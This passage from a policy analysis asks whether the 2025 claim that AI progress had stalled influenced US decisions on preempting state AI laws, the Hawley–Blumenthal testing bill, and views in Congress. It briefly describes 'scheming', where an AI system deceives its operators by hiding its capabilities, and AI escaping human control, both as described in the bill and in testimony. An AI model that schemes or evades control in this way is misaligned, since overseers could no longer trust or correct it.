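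The budget bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate, while the NDAA needed 60 votes. That made the second attempt harder, regardless of what members thought of GPT-5. Trump's public support made it easier, at least among Republicans. These opposing changes could hide a small effect of the slowdown claim.

The state laws at stake had also changed. In early July, Congress was debating a ban on state frontier AI laws before any existed. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) listed three main frontier bills that month, in California, New York and Michigan. By November, California's governor had signed that state's bill, so preemption would have cancelled an existing law. This gave the industry more reason to push for preemption and California's members of Congress more reason to resist it.

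The first attempt also left a fuller public record than the second. It produced several public drafts, floor speeches and a recorded vote, while Scalise and his allies negotiated the second in private and never released a text. Their silence about GPT-5 is therefore weaker evidence than the silence at the September hearing, where members spoke in public and could easily have mentioned it.

Republican leaders also had an alternative the second time, because the White House had drafted an executive order against state AI laws. According to a news report reposted by the blog Spiegelstuff (2025), they asked Trump to hold the order back while they tried to get preemption into the NDAA. He signed it nine days after Scalise conceded.

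## The December 2025 executive order against state AI laws

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, nine days after House Republicans gave up on putting preemption in the NDAA. Of the six decisions, the slowdown claim had the best chance of influencing this one, because two of the people in charge at the White House had already endorsed the claim, while someone would have had to bring it to the people in charge in Sacramento and Albany. David Sacks had called AGI overhyped in August, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) reports that he championed the order. Sriram Krishnan, who had also dismissed the idea of imminent AGI in August, later used "we" when he described the decision to issue the order.

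### The draft and the signed order

A draft titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy", dated 19 November, leaked to the press. Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025) reported that Sacks had a part in most of the work the draft assigned to federal agencies. The final version, Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), kept most of the draft's structure.

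Trump gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It can argue that a law interferes with interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful. The Commerce Department had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States with laws on the list would become ineligible for leftover federal broadband money not meant for building networks. Funding from the same broadband programme had also been at stake in the July moratorium. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their grants. A state with an offending law could still get such a grant if it agreed not to enforce the law while the grant lasted.

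The order also requires the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. The Federal Trade Commission must explain when a state law that requires changes to a model's truthful answers forces a company to deceive consumers. Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, must draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state laws.

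| Subject | Draft of 19 November | Order of 11 December |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Criticised as speculative | Not mentioned |
| Laws the task force may challenge | State AI laws in general | Those that conflict with national AI policy |
| States that lose broadband money | Those whose laws conflict with the policy | Those whose conflicting laws are "onerous" |
| Exceptions in the bill for Congress | None | Child safety, data centres, states' own use of AI |
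| Harm to start-ups | Not mentioned | Given as a reason |

Most of these changes softened the order. They also answered objections from the people who had just defeated preemption for the second time, which is probably why the White House made them. The order no longer named SB 53 but could still target it. The Commerce Department's list must include laws that may compel AI developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and SB 53 consists largely of disclosure duties.

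The exceptions are narrower than Sacks made them sound. At the signing, he said of state laws, "We're not going to push back on all of them," and gave children's safety as an example (Hendrix, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*, 2025). The exceptions apply only to the bill that he and Kratsios had to write. Nothing in the order stops the task force from suing over a child safety law, or the Commerce Department from listing one. The Center for American Progress complained in *President Trump's AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat* (2025) that the order broke the administration's promise to exempt such laws. On the text alone, that complaint is fair, though the administration could still choose to leave those laws alone.

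### The reasons in the text

In the order, Trump complains that fifty different sets of state rules make compliance hard, particularly for start-ups. He also says that some state laws force companies to build ideological bias into their models, citing a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, and that some states regulate conduct beyond their borders. He argues that these problems could make the United States lose its race with foreign adversaries.

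The pace of AI progress is not among the order's reasons. Where Trump touches on it, he contradicts the claim that progress had stalled, writing that "we remain in the earliest days of this technological revolution". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet published with the order, makes the same case and calls AI a "new frontier" for America to dominate. The argument in both documents depends on AI becoming much more important than it was at the time.

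The leaked draft of the order came closer. According to the transcription in *Rumored Trump EO*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the draft said California had based SB 53 on the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose a catastrophic risk. It blamed such laws on people with a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy", meaning an attempt to frighten legislators into passing rules that protect established companies from competition.

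Of the documents in the cases so far, this White House text comes closest to written evidence of the slowdown claim, and it is about a frontier AI law. Someone who expected AGI within a few years would probably not have called the risk purely speculative. But before GPT-5, lobbyists in New York had also called the dangers speculative while expecting AI to improve fast. The White House drafters' text already included the line about "the earliest days", so they too doubted that AI was dangerous while expecting it to improve.

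The White House then deleted the passage, which contained the draft's only sentence expressing doubt about catastrophic risk. That would have been an odd choice if such doubt had been central to the case for the order. But the deletion doesn't show that anyone had changed their mind. Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline* called the signed order "less inflammatory" than the draft, and a president who wanted governors to cooperate had good reason to leave out insults.

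### What Sacks and Krishnan said

Krishnan told a Politico conference on 16 September that "we don't want California to set the rules for AI", partly because the US is "in a race with China", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025). He compared AI with the internet in the 1990s, which makes sense only if most of AI's growth is still to come, and warned that strict rules could stifle it at this early stage.

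At another event that month, Krishnan explained how he would judge who was winning the race. "The metric is market share," he said in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*, and he wanted most of the world to use American chips, models and applications. His doubts about AGI may have influenced this definition. If a company were about to build AGI, getting there first would matter more than global sales. A focus on market share suits someone who expects AI to remain an industry like others, only bigger. But the administration was interested in market share before GPT-5 came out, so the idea can't have come from the model's disappointing launch.

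Sacks objected mostly to the number of state laws. On the All-In podcast in the autumn, he described a "regulatory frenzy" in the states and warned that Colorado's law would lead to "woke AI", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. He thought SB 53 was not bad by itself, but that start-ups would struggle if every state had its own reports and deadlines. It would have been natural for him to add that a law about catastrophic risk was pointless because the risk had receded, but he did not.

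On 8 December, three days before the signing, David Sacks presented preemption as a constitutional matter. He wrote on X that a company could develop a model in one state, train it in a second and run it in a third, and that this was "clearly interstate commerce" (quoted in MRC Free Speech America, 2025). Benzinga's *Trump's AI Czar David Sacks Supports President's 'One Rulebook' For The Technology* (2025) reported that he called the issue "a question of jurisdiction". This argument does not depend on how quickly AI is improving.

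Sacks and Krishnan defended the order on television the day after the signing. Sacks told Bloomberg that fifty state regimes would be hard on small companies (Insurance Journal). Krishnan told CNBC that companies should not have to deal with more than 1,000 state regulations already on the books (New India Abroad, *White House will work with Congress on single framework for AI*). That was a large exaggeration, since Sacks had said at the signing that legislators had introduced more than 1,000 bills and passed just over 100. In January, Sacks told a Davos audience that 1,200 state laws and a "fit of pessimism" could make America lose the AI race (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*).

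### The interview with Hugh Hewitt

Sacks spoke at greatest length about the dangers of AI on 16 December, in an interview with the conservative radio host Hugh Hewitt (The Hugh Hewitt Show's *David Sacks, President Trump’s Czar On AI* (2025)). Hewitt asked whether he had ever felt like Robert Oppenheimer after the first atomic bomb test. Sacks replied that he was "not that worried" about catastrophe. He said AI was quite different from nuclear weapons because it was a consumer technology and anyone could use the best models on a phone.

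This resembles his August argument about the even spread of capability, and it is no more reassuring. If a model could help someone build a weapon, the danger would be greater if every consumer had access to that model.

Hewitt later asked whether advanced civilisations inevitably destroy themselves with their own technology. Sacks said the idea was "pretty much in the realm of science fiction" and that a chatbot was "really like a better web search", with no mind or aims of its own. The chatbot remark was the closest he came, in defending the order, to claiming that AI progress had slowed. But it was about what a chatbot is, and a system without aims of its own could still become far more capable. It was also a poor description of the technology, because companies were already selling agents that could carry out long programming tasks.

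When Hewitt raised the possibility of an AI bubble, a subject closer to a plateau, Sacks denied that there was one, pointing out that companies were using all the chips they bought. He credited AI with about half of America's economic growth and predicted that future wars would be "algorithm wars". Asked whether the first country to make a breakthrough might gain an exponentially growing advantage, he said it was possible, although in August he had dismissed a similar prediction about companies.

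Sacks described AI as modest when discussing its dangers and as decisive when discussing China. These descriptions are compatible, since a technology can transform an economy without escaping human control, but his case for preemption depended on the second. When Hewitt turned to the order, Sacks talked about fifty regulators, start-ups, California's market power and China, and did not mention his doubts about catastrophe.

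His complaint about SB 53 was also weak. He now called the law "burdensome in and of itself", though in the autumn he had said it was not bad by itself. He said that big companies could afford to comply but "little tech" would get tangled up in it. But SB 53 puts developer duties on a start-up only if it trains a frontier model, and those duties are light. Only California, not all fifty states, had such a law on the day he spoke. New York became the second state three days later, when Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act.

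If Sacks's real reason for the order was that he considered frontier laws unnecessary, he had no need to give a poor argument instead, because he had just told a national radio audience that catastrophe was science fiction. Since he didn't use that point to defend the order, he probably did not consider it his best argument. However, the slowdown claim was harder to defend by then. Transformer counted three new frontier models in the month before the order, each plausibly the best yet.

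### When each man first favoured preemption

Sacks supported preemption at least two months before GPT-5 was released. In a June 2025 post on X, he called the proposed moratorium on state laws the "correct small government position", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025). In the same post, he asked for a "moderate and innovation-friendly" federal regime that would help the United States win the AI race. He gave essentially the same reasons in December.

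Krishnan's position is harder to date. His remark about California came five weeks after GPT-5, but he may have said something similar earlier. Fortune (2025) reported in July that he and Sacks had produced the administration's AI Action Plan, and the White House fact sheet presents the December order as carrying out that plan's call to remove onerous regulations. In July 2026, Krishnan said on the lawyer John Quinn's podcast, Law, disrupted, that he and Sacks "came in with a very strong worldview" and thought that the Biden administration had cared only about existential risks and that this was the wrong way to compete with China.

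People tend to remember their past views as more consistent than they were, but there is evidence from the time, because Trump revoked Biden's order on AI in January 2025. Krishnan very likely opposed strict AI regulation before August, but it is less certain that he already wanted to stop the states in particular from regulating it.

Others in the White House wanted preemption before GPT-5's release. On 23 July, Trump called for a single federal standard. A week later, Kratsios urged Congress to override state laws and said the executive branch could take only "pretty niche" action by itself, according to Whitford (2025) in *US AI policy lead Kratsios urges Congress to preempt state laws*.

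If, as Kratsios's remark suggests, the White House thought in July that it could do little without Congress, something must have persuaded it to try anyway by November. The slowdown claim spread during those months, but there were more direct causes. Congress had already rejected the moratorium, Newsom had signed SB 53, and the attempt to use the NDAA was in trouble, which left an executive order as the main tool.

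### Belief or prior aim

The argument that Sacks and Krishnan believed the slowdown claim starts with what the order omits. Trump wanted to remove state safety rules before any federal rules existed to replace them. He wanted a future national framework to protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyright and safeguard communities, but he did not list catastrophic risk. Removing the state rules would have been a serious gamble if the White House expected AGI within a few years, whereas advisers who thought AGI was remote could conclude that the country was losing nothing of value. On this reading, Sacks and Krishnan would have wanted preemption anyway, but the slowdown claim made it seem safe to preempt state laws without a federal replacement.

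The order's aim may have predated the claim that AI progress had stalled. Sacks wanted the moratorium in June, before GPT-5 disappointed anyone, and that proposal contained no federal safety rules either, so he was already willing to do without them. The list in the order can also be explained more simply, as an offer to the Republicans who had defeated the moratorium, few of whom had asked for protection against catastrophe. It covers each of Senator Blackburn's objections to the moratorium, about children, creators and conservatives, and adds a concern about communities near data centres.

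Bloomberg Government described the order as the culmination of months of pressure from OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz. Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* noted that the draft's argument about interstate commerce closely resembled one that Andreessen Horowitz had published in September. That argument relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that bars states from burdening interstate trade too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law. Transformer later maintained that the industry had not asked for this order, because a legally doubtful one would create more uncertainty. Both accounts may be right, since companies that had lobbied for a federal law could still welcome an order as second best.

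The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* saw a contradiction between Sacks's positions on chip exports and state laws, and attributed it to a wish to enrich technology billionaires. Sacks gave Hewitt a different explanation, that selling older chips takes revenue from the Chinese company Huawei and keeps Chinese developers dependent on American software. This strategy may not work, but it is coherent, so the apparent contradiction doesn't prove a financial motive.

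If Krishnan and Sacks supported preemption because they believed AGI was remote, their support should have weakened as models improved. By July 2026, shortly after leaving the White House, Krishnan believed that "we are riding this exponent" and that models would keep getting better faster, but he still defended preemption and the December order. Sacks also kept to his position. In May 2026 he helped to stop a planned order on AI and cybersecurity hours before Trump was due to sign it, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). In August, after leaving his post as AI adviser, he warned that voluntary safety standards could be a "Trojan horse" for compulsory ones (Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026)).

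This favours the prior aim as the explanation. The evidence is quite strong for Krishnan, whose view of AI progress seems to have changed while his view of state laws did not. It is not conclusive, because people often keep supporting a policy after losing the belief that led them to it, especially if they have defended it in public. Krishnan made one concession to the new evidence by supporting early government access to models with dangerous hacking abilities. His estimate of what AI could do apparently affected how much federal oversight he would accept, but not whether he wanted states to regulate.

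Private records could help show whether a belief that progress had slowed influenced the order. A White House memo from autumn 2025 in which officials dismissed the risk of having no safety rules because progress had slowed would support that view. A version of the order from before 7 August would be strong evidence against it, as would a message in which Sacks admitted that models were improving fast but pressed for preemption anyway.

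Trump signed the order, and nothing suggests that he thought AI was levelling off. At the ceremony he joked that people should have called it "Supreme Intelligence". Wichita Liberty's *Trump Signs Executive Order Centralizing AI Regulation Under Federal Control* (2025), an AI-assisted summary of the transcript, reports that he answered "Both" when a reporter asked whether he worried more about losing to China or about AI's threat to humanity. He also said that he had not needed a briefing because the matter was simple. Presidents often say such things, but the remark is consistent with what sources told Axios in May 2026, that Trump "just hates regulation".

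The slowdown claim did not cause the White House to support preemption, and the administration would probably have issued much the same order even if GPT-5 had impressed everyone. The claim may have made Sacks and Krishnan more comfortable with preempting state safety rules without replacing them. Even that effect is hard to separate from their doubts about existential risk, which they already held when they came to Washington, before talk of a plateau began.

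### What the order changed in 2026

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Sacks told Hewitt that the order was a roadmap to preemption, "not the preemption itself", and that the Justice Department had always had the power to sue states. Transformer predicted that California and New York would probably ignore the order while the courts dealt with it, and reported that some states were already planning to sue.

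The pressure was easiest to see in Republican states. Briefly's *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* reported that, shortly before the Commerce Department's list was due, the White House was telling states to back off AI laws in almost all cases until Congress had passed a federal framework. Fifty Republican state lawmakers objected in a joint statement, defending bills on the risks at leading AI laboratories as consistent with conservative principles. The same report quotes a remark that one bill was "unfortunately dead". State bills fail for many reasons, so one bill's failure is weak evidence of what the order achieved, but the lawmakers evidently took the pressure seriously.

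Democratic states continued to regulate AI after the order. Hochul signed the final text of the RAISE Act in late March. Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* (2026) reported that by early April, California was extending its regulation of AI on several fronts and Newsom had signed an AI order of his own. On the day Trump signed his order, Newsom's office had accused the president of "grift and corruption" (California Governor's Office's *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025)). Trump's order may therefore have had the most effect in Republican states, whose laws worried Sacks least. He had said in the autumn that their proposals generally had a lighter touch.

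The promised bill was slow to develop. Kratsios gave House members few details in January, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026). On 20 March the White House published a legislative framework. It changed no law by itself, as the law firm Morgan Lewis told clients in *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026). Within a week, Sacks predicted that Congress could pass a bipartisan law within months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tech Adviser Sees Path to AI Bill That Even Democrats Like* (2026). House Democrats had meanwhile introduced a bill to counteract federal action against state AI laws, with a companion bill from Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii, according to Nextgov's *White House official advocates for a ‘give and take’* (2026).

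By June, states were passing stronger AI laws than before, and the White House was negotiating again. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House offered to support some of Congress's technology bills, on children's online safety and deepfakes, in return for preemption of some state AI laws. Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium a year earlier, led the talks. At the end of July, Krishnan was "very hopeful" about a national law but could not say whether Congress would pass one.

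## The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and what Congress believed about AI progress

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the Senate on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. The Senate did not take up this federal safety bill, even as the White House was trying to get rid of state AI laws. Members of Congress who thought AI had levelled off might have ignored such a bill, or never written one, and no vote or veto message would record why.

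### What the bill would require

The bill would cover AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in SB 53. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a model's code, weights and training data. A developer that refused could not release the model, even as open-source software, and would owe at least $1 million for each day of violation.

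The department would estimate how likely each model was to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control and "scheming", in which a system deceives its operators, for instance by hiding what it can do. It also covers the risk that terrorists or foreign adversaries turn a model into a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition and the labour market. Hawley and Blumenthal were evidently worried about more than catastrophe, and a plateau in AI progress would not have removed their concerns about jobs or civil liberties.

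The bill bars a release only if the developer has stayed out of the testing programme or withheld information, so a company that cooperated could release its model even if it did badly in the tests. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it, was stricter because it banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. But neither state law would have let officials demand a model's weights.

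The bill defines loss of control very loosely. It lists seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which is enough, and only one mentions harm to humanity. Another is behaviour contrary to an operator's instructions, which, read literally, includes a customer service chatbot ignoring an instruction to keep its answers short. Testers could find this sort of "loss of control" in every model, so Congress would learn little about danger from such findings.

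The bill defines superintelligence more carefully. A system qualifies only if it can pursue broad goals by itself for long periods, match or exceed people in most areas, and potentially change itself in ways that might evade human control. The second condition is close to the usual meaning of AGI, so a system need not be smarter than people to count as a superintelligence under the bill. If a superintelligence seemed likely to emerge, the department would have to propose ways to prevent or manage it, including possible nationalisation. The Secretary of Energy would also have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on licences and monitoring computer hardware. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

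Hawley and Blumenthal had not accepted the slowdown claim. Their bill opens by declaring that the country needs a testing programme as AI "advances toward human-level capabilities in virtually all domains". In the press release *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Hawley warned that the technology's risks "continue to grow unchecked and underreported". The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress test results on which to base later decisions, and the tests would have been a good way to find out whether AI had stalled. A senator who doubted that AI was still advancing could therefore still have voted for the bill.

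### Why the bill stayed in committee

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz chairs. In June 2026 that referral was still the bill's latest action, according to LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*.

Most bills die in committee, and Congress had been slow to regulate AI well before GPT-5. While promoting SB 1047, Scott Wiener told the San Francisco Chronicle (2024) that, apart from the TikTok ban, Congress had "passed no major technology regulation since computers used floppy disks". The number of organisations lobbying on AI nearly tripled between 2022 and 2023, to 460. In ABC News's *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, lawmakers and lobbyists said the industry's campaign had worked, and pointed to the lack of movement on any bill to regulate AI.

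This bill also had disadvantages of its own. Cruz wanted Congress to override state laws and had published his own framework for AI legislation. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) noted on the day the bill was introduced that the White House was warning that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China. In December, Hawley told Quartz that technology companies "flood the zone with money" and lobbyists, as they had done over social media. Hawley had an interest in blaming his opponents' money, but his account fits what happened to AI bills in earlier years.

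Cruz's 2026 remarks are better evidence. After Anthropic had alerted the government to the abilities of its Mythos model, he told Raw Story (*Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*) that there was "no doubt" AI advances were still exponential, with "very real downside risks". Preemption was still his top priority, and he had not decided between a sweeping package and several narrow bills. So the bill did not advance even though the chairman believed AI was progressing rapidly. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that in September 2026, with other proposals in circulation, members of Congress were still exploring their options on AI safety.

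The other obstacles were therefore enough to hold up the bill, though the claim that AI progress had stalled may have added to them in the autumn of 2025. A chairman doesn't have to explain why he hasn't scheduled a hearing, so the lack of any trace of the claim's influence is weaker evidence that it had none here than it was in New York, where Hochul had to explain her changes in writing.

In late October, Hawley introduced a narrower bill, to ban AI companions for minors, and seven Democratic senators supported it, according to Quartz. His testing bill had started with the support of one Democrat. Members of Congress had preferred bills about harm to children over bills about future models since at least 2024, so the difference in support may not mean that senators had stopped worrying about future models.

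### Doubts in Congress before the slowdown narrative

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, said in 2023 that the most advanced AI systems had him "freaked out", and he called for regulation. A year later he was co-chairing the House task force on AI and had become more cautious about regulating. He told Politico that fear of frontier models was not enough to justify a law, and said, "I would need to know what is the threat or the harm." The task force's chairman, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called licences for frontier AI "the wrong path". He said his colleagues had become more realistic and understood that the dangers did not include "an army of evil robots rising up to take over the world".

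Politico connected this change of tone to lobbying. IBM, Meta and their allies had spent months telling members of Congress that AI was more a business opportunity than a threat to humanity, and that strict rules would help China. Neither Lieu nor Obernolte said that models had stopped improving. Lieu wanted someone to specify the harm, which is reasonable to ask of any regulator and doesn't depend on a forecast of AI progress.

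Other Democrats in Congress made a similar argument about SB 1047. In August 2024, Zoe Lofgren of California wrote to Wiener that his bill was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. She also objected that there were not yet standard tests to show whether a model could cause critical harm. The House Science Committee Democrats published her letter. Several members of Congress later made much the same points in a joint letter, according to the San Francisco Chronicle.

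Leading members of Congress were already unmoved by catastrophic risk in late 2024, for reasons unrelated to GPT-5, so the model's release is aiweak explanation for any indifference in late 2025. Some of those members had also become more concerned since then. In July 2025 Lieu said the world was "entering the era of AI agents". Ro Khanna, another California Democrat, had worried that SB 1047 would stifle innovation, but at a hearing in June 2025 he asked whether some high-risk AI should need mandatory outside checks.

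### The June 2025 hearing on China

Khanna asked that question on 25 June 2025, six weeks before GPT-5's release, at a hearing of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions* quotes an assessment that the hearing was the most "AGI-serious" discussion Congress had ever held. Transformer wrote that such awareness would have been "unthinkable just months ago".

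Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, testified that AI amounting to "a country of geniuses in a data center" could be possible by late 2026 or early 2027. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, distinguished the contest with China for commercial and military advantage from a race towards superintelligence. He described the second race as "humanity against time", because people might lose control of superintelligence whichever country built it first. Beall asked Congress for a classified programme to test whether models could escape human control or be used as weapons. Hawley and Blumenthal proposed much the same thing three months later, so the central idea of their bill had reached Congress before GPT-5 came out.

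Fourteen members spoke, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). Four used the terms AGI or superintelligence: Raja Krishnamoorthi, Neal Dunn, Ritchie Torres and Jill Tokuda. Others discussed the same possibilities in plainer words. The members' policy conclusions differed widely.

| Member | View of advanced AI | What the member wanted |
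|---|---|---|
| Krishnamoorthi, Democrat | AGI could break loose from human control | No release until people know a system is safe |
| Tokuda, Democrat | Any country might lose control of its systems | Strong oversight and no cuts to technical agencies |
| Torres, Democrat | The first country to superintelligence will dominate the century | More electricity, including tax credits for clean energy |
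| Johnson, Republican | Anyone who feels no urgency "is not paying attention" | Safety work that does not slow the race with China |
| Moran, Republican | AI will soon do its own research, sometimes beyond human control | Freedom for American innovators and a red line for China |

Dusty Johnson's remarks show how little one can infer from alarm alone. He suspected that the witnesses had "scared the hell out of" many members, then asked whether too much attention to safety might make America lose the race. Clark answered that safety helps to sell AI, as airbags and seat belts helped to sell cars. Another witness, the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken, thought Johnson was right to worry.

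A claim that AI had stalled would have weakened all five of these positions, including the two that favoured speed. Krishnamoorthi said he was working on an AGI Safety Act. If the reception of GPT-5 influenced that plan, the evidence would probably be in his staff's drafts and emails, because members of Congress rarely announce that they have lost interest in a bill.

### What members said from September to December

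Members of Congress who spoke about advanced AI after GPT-5's release continued to treat progress as rapid. At a House hearing on the future of AI on 17 September, Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, submitted an article on AlphaEvolve, a Google system that designs algorithms (U.S. House of Representatives, *Shaping Tomorrow*, 2025). The next day, at the hearing on preemption, Kevin Kiley called the growth in AI's abilities exponential. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill eleven days later.

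Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont said in July that very knowledgeable people feared humans would lose control of AI. His later op-ed, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, focused more on jobs. He quoted Elon Musk's prediction that AI and robots would replace all jobs, and asked how people would then pay for food and housing. He did not accuse Musk of overselling AI, as GPT-5's critics accused Altman. In December, Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, told Quartz that AI was a real opportunity "if we get it right", which does not suggest that he thought progress had stalled.

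These remarks come from people who chose to talk about AI. The June hearing was about China, while most of the later debate was about children and state laws, so fewer references to AGI in the autumn could reflect a change of subject. A fairer comparison would count mentions of AGI in the Congressional Record each month as a share of all mentions of AI.

*What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a broader count but doesn't break it down by month. The writer used Anthropic's Claude to search for every member's public statements on AI, then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to score how seriously each member took AGI. The search found no substantial quotations for 151 members. The post names 21 who take AGI seriously, about 4 percent of Congress: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Sanders, an independent. The writer checked many quotations and found few errors, but warned that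 the scores were noisy. One reader pointed out that a politician can express concern about a problem and still vote against every bill on it.

Seven of the 21 worried mainly or only about losing to China. One was Brett Guthrie, whose committee had released the moratorium. He apparently took AGI seriously and still wanted to ban state AI regulation for a decade.

The low total also limits the effect a slowdown claim could have had. If about 4 percent of members publicly took AGI seriously, there were few whom the claim could have persuaded to stop. It could still have kept others from starting to take AGI seriously, and Transformer had hoped in June that many would.

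### Whether the expected pace changes support for regulation

In its forecast, Transformer assumed that people who think AI has stalled see less risk in it, and that people who see less risk want less regulation. Decent evidence supports the second assumption. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States. People who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to support regulation, as were people who knew more about AI. Political ideology made no clear difference. These are correlations, so they don't show that reassuring people about AI would reduce their support for regulation.

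Other surveys provide little evidence about how people viewed the pace of AI progress. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used answers from 1,099 Americans in 2023 to study support for slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems. Its main predictors were trust and perceived risk, and it did not include how soon people expected powerful AI. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and recorded both their stated preferences and whether they signed online petitions. Respondents knew little about AI, but they were pessimistic about its effect on jobs and showed substantial demand for government action. People who know so little about AI probably don't change their opinions about it when a new model disappoints programmers.

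The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the first assumption most directly, in an experiment described in their article in The Journal of Politics and summarised in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups each read a different year (2026, 2030 or 2060) by which experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions. The fourth group got no date. Everyone then answered questions about their worries and about policies such as job retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

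The earlier dates did not increase support for any of these policies. Taken together, the three forecasts made people modestly more concerned about unemployment but did not change their policy preferences. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about losing a job, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), perhaps because it seemed more believable. If so, a more modest forecast can cause more concern than a dramatic one, the opposite of what Transformer feared.

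The experiment is strong evidence only against large effects. If the groups were equal, each had about 610 people, and the margin of error for the difference between two groups on a yes-or-no question would be nearly six percentage points. Menon and Zhang could easily have missed a shift of three points. They also asked about jobs rather than catastrophe, and they varied the date of a breakthrough. Someone who hears "2060" still expects the breakthrough to come, whereas the claim in 2025 was that progress had stopped.

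Legislators might react differently from the public, since they have staff, hear from lobbyists and vote on bills. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) is the closest survey, but it covered local officials, who don't vote on state or federal frontier laws, and it was conducted in 2022 and 2023, before the claim that AI progress had stalled. An experiment could test this by giving state legislators either a gloomy or a favourable account of GPT-5 and then asking whether they would vote for a bill like SB 53.

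Experts on AI's economic effects also disagree more about its consequences than its pace. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports on a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 proven forecasters and 401 members of the public, which ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026, when talk of a plateau was still common. The economists, specialists and forecasters nevertheless expected AI in 2030 to be far more capable than current systems. They disagreed about growth and jobs mostly because they had different views of how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they expected it at different times. Johnson and Krishnamoorthi differed in the same way in June.

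Transformer and Mowshowitz treated it as obvious that policymakers who believed in a slowdown would care less about regulation. Nobody has shown this for legislators, and the best experiment on the public found no sign of a similar effect. This makes it less likely, before looking at the records, that the slowdown narrative changed any of the six decisions. If the initial probability of influence is 20 percent, and real influence would leave a trace 40 percent of the time, then finding no trace lowers the probability to about 13 percent. The earlier illustration, which started at 50 percent, gave 38 percent.

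## The 2026 federal turn towards testing frontier models

In the spring of 2026, the Trump administration began looking for ways to test the most capable AI models before companies released them. Only months earlier, it had issued an order against state AI laws. By then, officials had strong evidence that AI was advancing fast, so their behaviour in the spring offers a comparison with 2025, when many people thought progress had stalled.

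### The alarm over Mythos

In early April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Mythos was a general-purpose model, and it had also improved outside hacking. Mowshowitz's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* quotes METR's estimate that an early version could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. That is about seven times the figure for GPT-5, though METR's range for Mythos was wide, from 8.5 to 55 hours.

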